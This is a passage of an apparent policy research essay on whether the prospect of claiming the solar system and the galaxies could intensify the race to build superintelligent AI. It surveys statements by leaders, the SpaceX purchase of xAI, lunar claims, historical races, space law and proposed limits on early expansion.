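A better experiment would use a shared disaster and change the winner's and loser's payoffs separately. The toy model predicts that people will take more risks if only the winner's payoff rises, fewer if only the loser's rises, and about the same number if both double. If people became more careful when both doubled, it would suggest that having more to lose restrains them more than these models assume.

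Experiments that pay volunteers small sums can't reproduce the stakes of superintelligence, and the history of AI companies is hard to interpret. A lab might shorten its safety tests in a year when its expected profits rose, but its rivals would probably have been catching up that year too, and either could be the cause. To separate the two effects, a researcher would need records of how long labs tested each system, what they expected to earn, and how far ahead they thought they were.

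War games with experienced officials could test whether the belief about space makes players take more risks. The organisers could give every group the same briefing about AI, and tell a randomly chosen half of the groups that the winner would also be able to take the solar system and keep it. They could then compare how many safety tests each group skipped and how often the side that was behind attacked. Because the models predict different effects depending on what happens to the loser, the game could be run in two versions. The claim about space should make players noticeably more reckless if the losing country would remain safe on Earth, but should make little difference to how fast they race if the loser would be conquered anyway.

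## Whether the people who shape AI hold the belief and act on it

A prize in space can change how governments and companies race for advanced AI only if the people running them expect to win it. Many powerful people want to be first in AI, and some of them also talk about settling other planets or the stars. Very few have publicly given space settlement as a reason for wanting to be first in AI.

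### What leaders say the winner will get

Governments mostly talk about money, military strength and influence on Earth rather than about space. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration predicted that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", then talked about power plants and chip factories. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, largely for economic growth and national security. Vladimir Putin went further that September, telling Russian students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world".

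Some people in the AI industry expect a lead in AI to last. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 for restricting chip exports to China. If China couldn't get enough chips, he wrote, the United States and its allies might take a "commanding and long-lasting lead", because AI systems can help build better AI systems. Leopold Aschenbrenner made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series about the military advantage that superintelligence would bring. Like the winner-take-all belief about space, both arguments involve a lasting lead, but that lead is over rivals on Earth.

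Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the clearest reference to the largest prize in May 2019, when he told an interviewer that the company could "maybe capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". He was explaining why OpenAI had capped its investors' returns. He thought it would be wrong for one group of investors to own so much. OpenAI dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told *Wired* in 2025 that people would "colonize the galaxy", starting around 2030, but he was describing a good future for humanity, not a reward for whoever gets there first.

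At least two heads of leading AI companies have thought about the galaxies. Neither has said the galaxies are a reason to hurry, and Altman was arguing for giving most of the winnings away.

### Musk and the purchase of xAI

Elon Musk has done more than any other AI leader to combine the pursuit of advanced AI with expansion into space. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, on 2 February 2026. Musk predicted that data centres in orbit would help pay for "self-growing bases on the Moon, an entire civilization on Mars", and finally "expansion to the Universe" (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*).

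Musk also wants to use all of the Sun's output. Telecompetitor, a trade publication, quotes him describing a million orbiting data centres as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", a term from astronomy for a society that uses all of its star's energy. He sees a way to launch a terawatt of computing capacity a year from Earth. At that rate, it would take about 390 trillion years to match the Sun's output, so the goal makes sense only if industry in space can copy itself. Phillips (2026) notes in *The Phrase Elon Musk Slipped Into SpaceX’s IPO Documents* that SpaceX plans factories on the Moon to support a far larger fleet, and that it admits relying on technology that doesn't exist yet.

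Musk even has a financial reason to colonize Mars. SpaceX's board granted him a billion shares, potentially worth $600 billion or more, which he receives only if the company's market value reaches $7.5 trillion and a permanent colony of at least a million people is living on Mars (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s proposed pay package in SpaceX’s IPO filing*). The terms don't require exclusive settlement, so Musk would get the same shares even if China had a bigger colony there.

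Musk's stated motive doesn't require excluding anyone either. SpaceX told investors that it doesn't want humans "to have the same fate as dinosaurs". Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive an asteroid should be glad if any country settles Mars, and should be wary of racing towards an AI disaster that could reach Mars too. Musk may have other motives, and he might think that only his own company will ever settle Mars.

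The purchase also made ordinary business sense. Roytburg reports that xAI was too deep in debt to raise the money it needed alone. In the first three months of 2026, SpaceX's AI business took in $818 million and spent $7.7 billion on equipment and other capital, while its satellite internet and rocket businesses made money. SpaceX puts its potential market at $28.5 trillion, with $26.5 trillion of that in AI. Fortune (2026) puts the space business's share at $370 billion, or a little over 1%. A chief executive could want to lead in AI for these financial reasons without caring about Mars. Pirate Wires (2026), a technology publication sympathetic to Musk, acknowledges that many people see the deal as a way to rescue xAI's investors or subsidise its research. It instead presents the deal as the culmination of Musk's career, arguing that AI needs more energy than Earth's power supplies and bureaucracies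 will provide.

Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts Musk's grand public claims with the more cautious language in the company's filing. The contrast is weak evidence of insincerity, since a company selling shares has to warn buyers about risks. Musk's public claims are also weak evidence of what he believes, because exciting plans help sell shares.

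Musk's private views matter more than most executives' because nobody at SpaceX can easily overrule him. The company's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that he would keep enough votes to decide who sits on the board. His public statements show that he wants to expand into space and is spending heavily on AI partly for that purpose, but not that he thinks the first to expand will own everything or that he would accept more danger from AI to be first.

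### Claims on the Moon and talk of the stars

Officials who talk about space are usually interested in places much closer than other galaxies. In August 2025, Sean Duffy, then acting head of NASA, said that the best part of the Moon has both ice and sunlight, and that America should get there first and "claim that for America". In *Return to the Moon*, Nelson and Schuman (2026) connect the remark with a plan to put a 100-kilowatt nuclear reactor near the lunar south pole by 2030. They couldn't tell whether Duffy was announcing a new policy or had chosen his words badly, and NASA's written directive on the reactor contained no such claim.

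On 3 November 2026, President Trump issued a proclamation about expanding to "the farthest depths of space" (reprinted in full in Cowing 2026, *Presidential Outer Space Proclamation*). In it, he promises American "space superiority for all eternity" and predicts that the nation that leads in space "will shape the future of humanity". The proclamation is closer to the winner-take-all belief than anything else an American president has signed, but it also describes space as belonging to "all humans" and doesn't mention AI.

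*Trump Issues "American Declaration of Freedom in Space"* (Smith, 2026) points out that the proclamation also gives no agency any money or instructions, and suggests that Trump may have timed it for a NASA air show that weekend. Two months earlier, he had posted a picture of the Moon with the words "The Moon is Ours". *Trump claims the US owns the moon* (Milovanovic, 2026) notes that he did this shortly after proposing new names for Lake Ontario and New Mexico. None of this is good evidence that Trump has a theory of galactic strategy, though a foreign government might read one into it.

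Strategists and commentators argue more seriously for taking territory. A paper from the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank for air and space power, calls for a military base and captured territory on the Moon. According to the EurAsian Times (2026), a meaningful lead there could let the United States or China set the rules in space for decades or even centuries. Others want America to leave the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids countries to claim territory in space. Pirate Wires' *Breaking the Outer Space Treaty and Ascending to the Stars* (2025) calls the treaty "space communism" and blames it for half a century of slow exploration. In Blaze Media's *Trump’s space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go*, Lintaro Donovan looks forward to mining leases and lunar helium-3, a rare gas that might sell for $20 million a kilogram. Donovan accepts that rivals might follow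 America out of the treaty, but expects the profits to keep everyone peaceful. The Ayn Rand Institute's journal *New Ideal* has also urged withdrawal, while an opinion piece in the *Washington Examiner* asked only for a new treaty that would allow private land ownership.

These writers fear coming second, but they want land, minerals and bases within the solar system. They also have a motive that predates the race for AI, since Americans were arguing about property on the Moon long before anyone expected superintelligence.

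The most quoted Chinese statement comes from Ye Peijian, the engineer who led China's lunar programme. In 2017, as The Daily Beast reported, he compared the Moon and Mars to islands that China disputes with Japan and the Philippines. If others go first, he said, "then they will take over, and you won't be able to go". He feared permanent exclusion, and thought later generations would blame China for failing to go when it could.

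China in Space's *China's Space Investments Avoids Conflict, USAF Study Finds* dismisses American warnings about Chinese land grabs on the Moon as a way to raise money for NASA. It argues that China bases its claims in the South China Sea on centuries of use, and has no such history on the Moon. This is a fair legal point, but Ye himself compared the Moon to disputed islands. He was also an engineer with a programme to fund, and his remark is weak evidence of why Chinese leaders want better AI. Dean Cheng, an analyst of China's space programme, writes in *China and the New Moon Race* (2025) that the rivalry is "only partly about space itself", because both governments use space to show that their technology, economy and political system are better. If he is right, they would compete for the Moon even if it had nothing of value.

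### A near-monopoly on getting to orbit

If American leaders hold this belief, they may soon be able to act on it more easily than anyone else. In an episode of Forethought's podcast *ForeWord* (2026), published on 10 November, the researcher Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discussed why SpaceX could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity once Starship, its largest rocket, is in regular use.

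SpaceX has launched more than 80% of all mass sent to orbit since 2023, according to *Making Life Multiplanetary*, an unofficial summary of the company's prospectus. A country with an 80% share launches four tons for every ton launched by the rest of the world, and a country with 99% launches 99, so the American lead over everyone else combined would have to grow about 25-fold to reach 99%. That growth depends on Starship becoming cheap as well as reliable. In an earlier conversation, Forethought's researchers assumed that data centres in orbit might be profitable if launch costs fell to about $100 a kilogram or less.

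Parrack and Davidson asked whether the United States could then "pull up the ladder" and keep its rivals out of space. One possible tool is Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, which would include interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can hit a nuclear missile on its way up could probably hit a rocket carrying satellites too. They also discussed whether a lead in space could compensate the United States if China's industry pulled ahead on Earth, which might give an American government a reason to seek dominance in space.

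Parrack expects the United States to build this capability but not use it, and there are good reasons to agree. Rivals could jam or hack the satellites, blind them with ground-based lasers, or attack the launch sites, all of which the two researchers considered. To close off space, the United States would also have to shoot down another nuclear power's rockets in peacetime. If orbital interceptors seemed able to stop most of China's nuclear missiles, China would have a reason to strike before the system was complete.

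Even if the current US president showed restraint, Beijing would still have to plan for the next one. Washington would also struggle to make a promise of restraint believable. Parrack and Davidson think the launch lead could therefore affect a wider bargain between the two countries even if they never race in space.

### The "permanent underclass" and shares in the galaxies

Among ordinary AI workers and investors, the popular version of the belief is about money. In 2025, people in San Francisco's technology industry began to joke, often nervously, that they had only a few years left to escape the "permanent underclass". They meant that AI would soon make human labour nearly worthless, so people who owned part of the AI economy would stay rich and everyone else would stay poor, with no way to work their way up. The hope of exchanging AI shares for galaxies extends the same reasoning to space.

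People can hold this fear without thinking about space, because it requires only that wages collapse and property survives. Its popularity therefore doesn't show how many people hold the winner-take-all belief. The fear might still speed up AI development by encouraging talented people to join AI companies, work very long hours and put their savings into the shares. It is harder to say whether it makes them less careful. An engineer whose future depends on one company's shares has a reason to oppose a delay that would let a competitor win, but would also lose everything if the company's AI caused a disaster.

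People's decisions about their shares are better evidence of what they believe than their online posts. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their stock at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. That was nearly two-thirds of the $10.3 billion OpenAI had allowed them to sell. Anyone with linear values who expected the shares to entitle them to galaxies should have kept every one. Someone with satiable values might sensibly sell some to be comfortable now, and the unsold third may reflect great optimism. But the sale suggests that many of the people closest to the technology treat AI shares much as other people treat shares in a successful startup.

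### What surveys and war games can show

There seems to be no published survey of company leaders or senior officials on who would own the solar system once machines outperform people. Existing surveys mostly cover other topics. In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, 69% of Americans thought it essential for their country to remain a world leader in space, but only 12% wanted NASA to make sending astronauts to the Moon a top priority, and 11% said the same about Mars. The public apparently cares more about leading in space than about settling it. A survey of 2,778 AI researchers that year, by Katja Grace and colleagues, covered when machines would outperform people and how likely they were to cause human extinction, but not who would own the solar system afterwards.

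War games come closer to real decisions. In Intelligence Rising, first developed in 2018, players act as governments and AI companies and make choices over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on structured interviews in which an expert interviewer asked the game's three senior facilitators to recall the 43 games they had run over about four years. In their experience, races destabilised the simulated world, and good outcomes nearly always needed cooperation between players who began with strong reasons to compete.

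This evidence fits the worry about races in general, but it can't distinguish a race for space from a race for power on Earth, because the facilitators didn't offer a prize in space to some groups and not others. They also run the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, which may affect both how people play and what the facilitators remember. Three people's recollections of 43 games are useful for suggesting what might happen, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it would.

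An anonymous survey could ask AI staff, investors and security officials how likely they think it is that the first actor to expand into space would keep nearly all of the solar system, and separately how likely that is for the stars. It should then ask how much extra risk of disaster they would accept to come first, once assuming that the winner gets space and once assuming that nobody does. The difference between those two answers would indicate how much the prospect of winning space affects the risk they would accept. The survey should also ask what they think their rivals believe, since a government that doesn't expect the winner to keep space may still race if it thinks its rivals do.

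Even a very good survey could miss the few people who make the decisions. The best evidence about them would be private records from the time, such as board papers, internal emails, intelligence assessments and notes from meetings about whether to delay a system. In a 2017 email to Musk, made public in his lawsuit with OpenAI, the company's co-founders wrote that he feared Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and that they didn't want a company structure that would let Musk become a dictator either. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) The email is direct evidence that fear of a rival's permanent rule influenced decisions at an AI company. To show the same for space, a researcher would need to find somebody arguing in private that a safety test should be shorter because the winner will get the solar system. If several companies opened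 their records on such decisions and space never came up, that would be strong evidence against the worry.

### The missile gap and the scramble for Africa

Two historical cases help to show whether beliefs of this kind can drive a race.

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many Americans believed that it was also far ahead in long-range nuclear missiles. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In early 1960, American intelligence projected that the Soviets would have 140 to 200 of these missiles ready by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign. By September 1961, analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers because of satellite photographs, and the true number was probably four.

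Kennedy had already sped up the American missile programme that March, and he didn't reverse course when the gap turned out not to exist. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The false belief helped start a build-up that continued without it, because the air force, members of Congress and contractors all wanted the missiles. The Soviets, who were behind, secretly sent missiles to Cuba in 1962, partly to catch up. So a mistaken belief about a race can make a real race more dangerous, and correcting the belief may come too late to prevent that.

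However, Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, a month before the build-up began. Politics and military habit may therefore explain much of the build-up. Americans also feared a Soviet attack more than they wanted any prize, so the episode is better evidence about the fear of losing than about the attraction of winning.

In the scramble for Africa, European powers raced for territory, going from control of about a tenth of the continent in 1880 to about nine-tenths by 1914. At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, they agreed that a country taking new land on the African coast had to notify the others and establish real authority there, a rule that became known as effective occupation. They intended the rule to prevent empty claims, but under it a government that waited could lose its chance. The powers soon applied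 similar reasoning inland.

Some politicians openly claimed land before they knew what it was worth. Lord Rosebery, then Britain's foreign secretary, said in 1893 that the country was "pegging out claims for the future". He was thinking about what later generations might need, much as Ye did when he spoke about the Moon. Other leaders claimed land without much faith in its value. Otto von Bismarck acquired several African colonies for Germany, yet told a visitor in 1888 that his map of Africa lay in Europe, meaning that his real concern was France and Russia. A government can enter a race for distant land because of rivalries closer to home, which is also how Cheng explains the new race to the Moon.

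The scramble for Africa is good evidence that fear of exclusion makes governments seize things faster, but weaker evidence that they will risk their own survival to do so. British and French forces met at Fashoda, on the Upper Nile, in 1898, and the two countries came close to war before France withdrew. European governments settled most of their other colonial disputes by agreeing on borders. They invited no Africans to the Berlin Conference, and Africans suffered most of the harm. The powers could bargain because losing a colony didn't threaten their safety in Europe. A country that lost a race to superintelligence might not be safe anywhere, so the comparison could understate the danger. The rule of effective occupation also didn't start the scramble, since France and Britain were already expanding in Africa, and new medicines, steamships and guns had made conquest much easier.

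### Whether warnings spread the belief

If few powerful people hold the winner-take-all belief, warning them about it may teach it to them. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar concern in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the harm of talking about an AI race from the harm of running one or of someone winning it. Talk alone can make governments feel threatened, make cooperation look naive, and make safety work seem to slow the country down. It can also start a race. They recommended presenting AI as a shared project for everyone's benefit.

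The history of OpenAI suggests that warnings about advanced AI can encourage people to build it. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Both men had been reading warnings about superintelligence, and they founded OpenAI that December. In 2023 Altman credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could kill everyone, with getting many people interested in building it and with being "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman may have been teasing him a little, but ambitious people can learn from an alarming description of a technology how powerful it might be.

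Nelson and Schuman worry that when senior American officials speak of claiming the Moon, other countries may give up on shared rules and plan to take territory of their own. Such talk can have this effect even if the officials don't mean it. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles were mostly bluff, but they helped produce an American build-up that he couldn't match.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project released AI 2040, its plan for managing advanced AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved its material on space out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would "get weirded out" by a discussion of how to auction galaxies. The material is still available in an epilogue and a supplement. The team was protecting its credibility, not trying to prevent a race. Its decision is modest evidence that the belief is rare in Washington,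 since people who already wanted to claim galaxies would be unlikely to find the subject strange.

Keeping quiet about the idea now would probably achieve little. Musk's announcements and Trump's proclamation reach far more people than papers on space governance do, and any government could ask an AI system what the winner of the race might gain. Silence would also mean that officials hear only the boldest version, that the leader in space will shape humanity's future, and not that a leader might fail to keep what it seizes or that a fifth of the solar system could satisfy almost any government. A writer who wants to warn officials without encouraging them to race can put those points first and avoid telling either side that the other has already started.

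## Delaying expansion and limiting early claims

A government has less reason to race to claim the solar system if it expects other countries to stop it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want a space grab to be clearly illegal, so that other countries would be more willing to oppose it early. Most of their proposals in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would only delay expansion and leave the question of who gets what for later.

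### What space law forbids now

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the foundation of space law, and the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Under Article II, the Moon and other celestial bodies are "not subject to national appropriation", so a country can't make territory there its own by claiming sovereignty over it, occupying it or using it. The treaty also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on the Moon. Governments must authorise and supervise their own companies in space, so the rules apply to private activity too.

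However, Article I lets every country "use" outer space, and the drafters didn't define the word. In *Race for Space Law*, Ari, a pseudonymous writer on Chinese foreign policy, describes two ways to read the ban in Article II. It might only stop a country from claiming the Moon, or it might also stop anyone from owning what they mine there. Ari thinks early drafts of the treaty support the stricter reading. On the looser reading, a company could mine an asteroid until nothing was left without anyone claiming the asteroid itself. A country that could use most of the solar system's metal this way wouldn't need to own the planets.

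The US Congress took the looser view in 2015, when it gave American companies the right to own what they extract. Luxembourg, Japan and the United Arab Emirates have passed similar laws. In 2020 the United States launched the Artemis Accords, a set of non-binding principles that treat mining as compatible with the 1967 treaty, and 53 countries had signed by January 2025. The Accords also provide for temporary "safety zones" around lunar operations, and other countries should coordinate before approaching them. The stated aim is to prevent accidents, but a zone around the best ice on the Moon would also give an advantage to whoever arrived first.

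China and Russia stayed out and are planning their own base, the International Lunar Research Station. According to Ari, China has signed more than 170 cooperation agreements for it but makes little effort to write general rules. Countries' behavior can still become law if it is consistent and they believe the law requires it. President Nixon gave Moon rock to 135 foreign heads of state in 1973, but he probably didn't feel legally obliged to, so his gifts created no duty to share. If dozens of countries mine the Moon for twenty years without objection, though, it will be harder to argue that the treaty forbids mining on a vast scale.

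Enforcement is weak too. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) argues that the treaty depends on its members' goodwill. Any member can also lawfully withdraw with a year's notice.

### The stalled conference

In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse thought governments would probably make major new agreements about space by around 2027. Two documents from UNOOSA, the UN's space office, provide some basis for this. The *UNISPACE IV Non Paper* called 2027 a "pivotal year" because separate talks on lunar activity, space resources and sustainability would come together then. The *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* proposed a conference from 12 to 23 July 2027, with space resources on the agenda.

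Those agreements now look unlikely to be reached on time. In *COPUOS at a turning point*, Martinez (2026) describes a meeting of the UN's space committee in June 2026 at which 84 countries failed to agree on holding the conference in 2027. The committee has 110 members and decides everything by consensus. The United States rejects the term "developing countries" in its documents, while China and others insist on it. The UN is also short of money and cut the meeting by a day. The committee failed to adopt its report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027.

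The conference could still happen. On the meeting's last day, the Italian chair proposed more talks followed by a "silence procedure", in which a proposal passes unless a member objects before a deadline (transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session, 858th meeting*, 2026). Italy would then take the result to the General Assembly. Russia supported the plan, and China repeated that it wanted the conference.

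A smaller UN working group is drafting principles on space mining. The principles will only be recommendations. The group's chair, Steven Freeland, told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026 that the group would hold up to six extra meetings and aim for consensus by 2027. Freeland and Ahmed's *Initial Draft Set of Recommended Principles for Space Resource Activities* (2025) still has brackets around disputed words, including "exclusively" before "peaceful purposes". Open Lunar Foundation's *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) reports disagreement over what counts as a space resource and possibly over what counts as science.

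None of this would limit self-copying factories or probes to other stars. It could still matter, because MacAskill and Moorhouse expect decisions about asteroid mining to set precedents for much larger claims, and the 1967 treaty has lasted nearly 60 years without much change.

### What the proposed limits would stop

The simplest proposals would restrict owning or using space resources through an outright ban, a requirement for UN approval, or a widely accepted norm. In *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill adds that the leading countries, especially the United States, could set a precedent by restraining themselves.

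A ban on ownership is meant to weaken the belief that the leader could keep what it took. Other governments would refuse to recognise its claims and might refuse to buy its metal, but this would matter little to a country that used everything itself. A limit on use would be more effective because it would also deny the leader the billionfold gain in energy that could make a lead on Earth permanent.

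Antarctica is a partial precedent. Twelve countries agreed in 1959 to freeze territorial claims there, the treaty's members later banned mining, and both rules have held. But no country has had to give up great wealth to obey them, so they are weak evidence of how a government would respond to a ban that required it to give up a claim to the Sun.

Some limits could start only when a condition is met. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest either the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of the size of Earth's. The limits would then apply when a leader in AI could become the leader in space, without restricting today's satellite and rocket companies.

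The second trigger needs a careful definition. Ari puts the space economy at $630 billion, with a forecast of $1.8 trillion by 2035. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, so by this measure space is already over halfway to 1%. Much of that money comes from services on Earth, such as satellite navigation and broadcasting, so a boom in those services could bring the rules into force decades too early. Counting only mines and factories beyond Earth would avoid this but might bring them in too late. Space industry would need fewer than seven doublings to grow from 1% of Earth's output to 100%, which would take about seven months if it doubled monthly. The UN working group has a five-year plan just to write recommendations. Governments would therefore have to agree on the full rules in advance and leave only the starting date open.

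MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest setting the AI trigger at the point when AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. This would probably come well before anyone had much industry in space. It would also be hard to measure from outside, and a company that wanted to avoid the rules could claim to be just under the threshold.

Governments have tried a conditional rule before. In the Moon Agreement of 1979, countries promised to create an international system for managing lunar resources once mining was about to become feasible. Fewer than 20 countries belong to the agreement, and the United States, China and Russia aren't among them. The L5 Society, an American group that wanted to build settlements in space, lobbied against it. Delaying a restriction evidently doesn't guarantee that powerful countries will accept it.

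### Permission to leave the solar system

MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose that nobody send a mission beyond the solar system without a high degree of international consensus. This targets the last step of the winner-take-all belief, that control of the Sun leads to control of the galaxies. They think a clause in a new treaty might attract little opposition because so few people in space law are thinking about the subject. The delay would give people time to use superintelligent advice before making a decision that might last forever.

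MacAskill would consider an exception for missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. Haqq-Misra describes one proposed research mission, Breakthrough Starshot, which would use a laser to push hundreds or thousands of tiny probes towards Alpha Centauri. But a research probe could also carry the machinery to start a settlement, and countries that can't agree on what counts as science would struggle to enforce the distinction.

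They would also have to decide how much agreement to require. If all 110 members of the UN committee had to agree, one government could block every mission forever, and the others would eventually be tempted to ignore the rule. A lower threshold might let a powerful bloc approve its own plans.

Sandberg's model suggests that a ban on leaving the solar system would do little to reduce competition for the industrial base on Earth and around the Sun, because the richer group can win most of the stars even if both wait. A ban would help mainly if governments used the delay to agree on what should happen afterwards.

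MacAskill's other suggestion is to have new rules expire unless governments renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should expire after 19 years. A better precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements. Negotiations on permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later. According to MacAskill, starting with temporary agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

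A temporary right, such as a 20-year licence to mine an asteroid, wouldn't entitle its holder to the asteroid forever. But if the holder's industry has grown a millionfold by the time the licence expires, evicting the holder may be impossible. Calendar time may also be the wrong measure when AI is changing the world quickly, so MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

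### Seeing a launch and stopping it

Military satellites can detect the heat of a rocket launch almost anywhere on Earth, and radars can follow what reaches orbit, but it is much harder to know what those objects contain. The United States objected that a Chinese and Russian draft treaty on weapons in space didn't explicitly ban weapons disguised as commercial equipment. Critics also pointed out that the draft had no way to check compliance.

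Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests "intense payload review" for every launch beyond orbit. Inspectors could check for self-replicating machines before launch. This seems feasible while a handful of companies and governments launch nearly everything, but they would have to let foreigners examine valuable technology. Public reporting is less developed. The United Nations (2026) recorded general agreement on a draft form for countries to report their space activities, but delegates still had to finalise it. Martinez says the UN office that registers space objects is struggling to keep its records up to date.

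Other countries could respond to a suspicious launch with sanctions or sabotage, or shoot down the rocket at the risk of war. Their best chance of stopping a grab would therefore be before launch, through inspections and pressure on the companies involved.

Once somebody has factories beyond Earth, they can build and launch probes that never pass through an inspected launch site. The energy needed would also stand out less. Sending one kilogram at 99% of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity now uses in eight hours, but someone who had captured the Sun's full output could supply that in less than two billionths of a second. (At a tenth of the speed of light, the same kilogram would need only about 25 seconds of humanity's energy use, so even a civilisation confined to Earth could send slow probes.) A consent rule for interstellar missions would therefore be very hard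 to enforce without limits on industry inside the solar system.

### Whether the leader would obey

A country with a decisive strategic advantage could break any treaty, since no coalition could punish it. A ban would have to work before any country gained that advantage, by giving other countries a clear signal to act. Under the current treaty, they might spend the crucial months arguing about what "use" means.

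The law might also restrain a leader through the leader's own AI systems. MacAskill supports requiring AI systems to follow the law, as a protection against coups. If the systems needed to run a space grab followed the law, a clear ban would give them grounds to refuse. That protection would fail if the leader could retrain the systems, change the law at home or withdraw from the treaty first.

How much a ban weakens the race on Earth depends on how much the racers trust it and what they expect to happen if it holds. The earlier toy model of two equal rivals can illustrate this. As before, each rival keeps a base value B if there is no disaster, and without any rules the winner also gets a prize P. If the rules hold, nobody gets P in one version of the model, and the rivals split it equally in the other. If the rules fail, the winner takes all of P in both versions.

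| Prize | Chance that the rules hold | Disaster risk if space stays closed | Disaster risk if space is later split |
|---|---|---|---|
| P = 10B | 50% | 51% | 34% |
| P = 10B | 90% | 28% | 8% |
| P = 10 billion B | 50% | 63% | 39% |
| P = 10 billion B | 90% | 63% | 10% |

Without any rules, the risks would be 57% for the smaller prize and 63% for the larger. A ban that is 90% reliable helps a lot when the prize is worth ten times what each side already has. It makes no visible difference when rivals with linear values want 10 billion galaxies, because a one-in-ten chance of those galaxies is still worth more to them than everything they have on Earth. With such rivals, closing space reduces the risk much less than if they expect a share once it reopens.

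### Cheating and rushing

A ban on expansion could reward whoever breaks it. If everyone else complies, a secret project would have no competitors, and a year of monthly doublings would make its industry about 4,000 times larger. MacAskill accepts that attempts to slow AI down face the same temptation, but he thinks countries would detect violations and respond, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He is more hopeful about limiting physical industry than software, since power stations and factories are visible and take time to build. This reasoning applies less well to a small factory on a distant asteroid, whose owner might gain a large lead before anyone noticed.

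Countries could protect themselves by keeping the ability to expand quickly if somebody cheated. But this would preserve some of the race, because each would still build rockets and robots in case the rules failed. Forethought also suggests export controls on technology needed for self-replication. These would reduce the number of actors able to cheat, but might leave the exporting country as the only one.

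A deadline can also cause a rush. The United States carried out 37 nuclear tests in the seven weeks before a testing moratorium took effect at the end of October 1958. Three years later, the Soviet Union ended the moratorium with a series of tests that included the largest bomb ever exploded. Neither country wanted to miss its chance to test, and the pause let the Soviet Union prepare to resume testing first.

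A rule that protected existing mines but banned new ones after 2030 would encourage companies to rush to build before the deadline. So would a limit that took effect once the space economy reached 1% of the size of Earth's, if companies expected to keep whatever they had already built. Applying the limit to both old and new operations would weaken that motive, although companies would object that the rules had changed after they invested. The end of a moratorium poses a similar problem. If everyone may leave the solar system on 1 January 2100, rivals have decades to prepare.

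### What delay would cost

Delaying expansion would put only a tiny fraction of galaxies out of reach. The edge of the reachable universe is about 16 billion light years away and moves inward by about one light year every year. Each year of delay therefore loses roughly one part in 5.5 billion of the reachable volume, or about two galaxies out of 10 billion. Waiting until 2100, a date Forethought mentions for a possible moratorium on interstellar travel, would lose fewer than 150 galaxies.

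People alive now could lose more from waiting for the solar system's resources, but they could still become much richer without leaving Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing the sunlight on less than 2% of the world's oceans or deserts would give humanity 100 times as much energy as it uses today. But if growth continued until fusion plants produced half as much power as the sunlight reaching Earth, their waste heat would warm the planet by tens of degrees. At that stage, moving industry into space would protect the environment, and a ban on expansion would force people to choose between stopping growth and damaging Earth.

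Delay also affects countries differently. The United States would give up its lead in space launch, but a ban could help the strongest economy on Earth by closing off space, the one place where a rival might overtake it.

A more immediate complaint from supporters of settlement is that companies won't spend billions on a mine if a later treaty might take away its output. Ari reports that American space companies want legal guarantees to protect their investments. Someone who sees a city on Mars as insurance against disaster on Earth might add that every decade of delay leaves humanity exposed. These are good reasons to oppose a blanket ban on using space resources, but much weaker reasons to oppose a limit that starts only when industry becomes enormous, or a rule about interstellar probes, since companies can pay for a mine on the Moon without owning another star. Law is also probably not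 the main obstacle to settlement. American companies have had the right to own extracted resources since 2015, but getting equipment to an asteroid and working there is still extremely expensive.

### A proposal for a space governance institute

Forethought proposes a research institute to work out these details. It calls the idea a "CSET for space", after the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank on technology and national security. The institute would start with practical questions, such as whether a data centre in orbit could escape its home country's AI regulations, and build expertise on larger ones. It might also argue for rules that space companies oppose. Forethought puts the industry's total lobbying spending at tens of millions of dollars a year, so a fairly small budget could make a difference.

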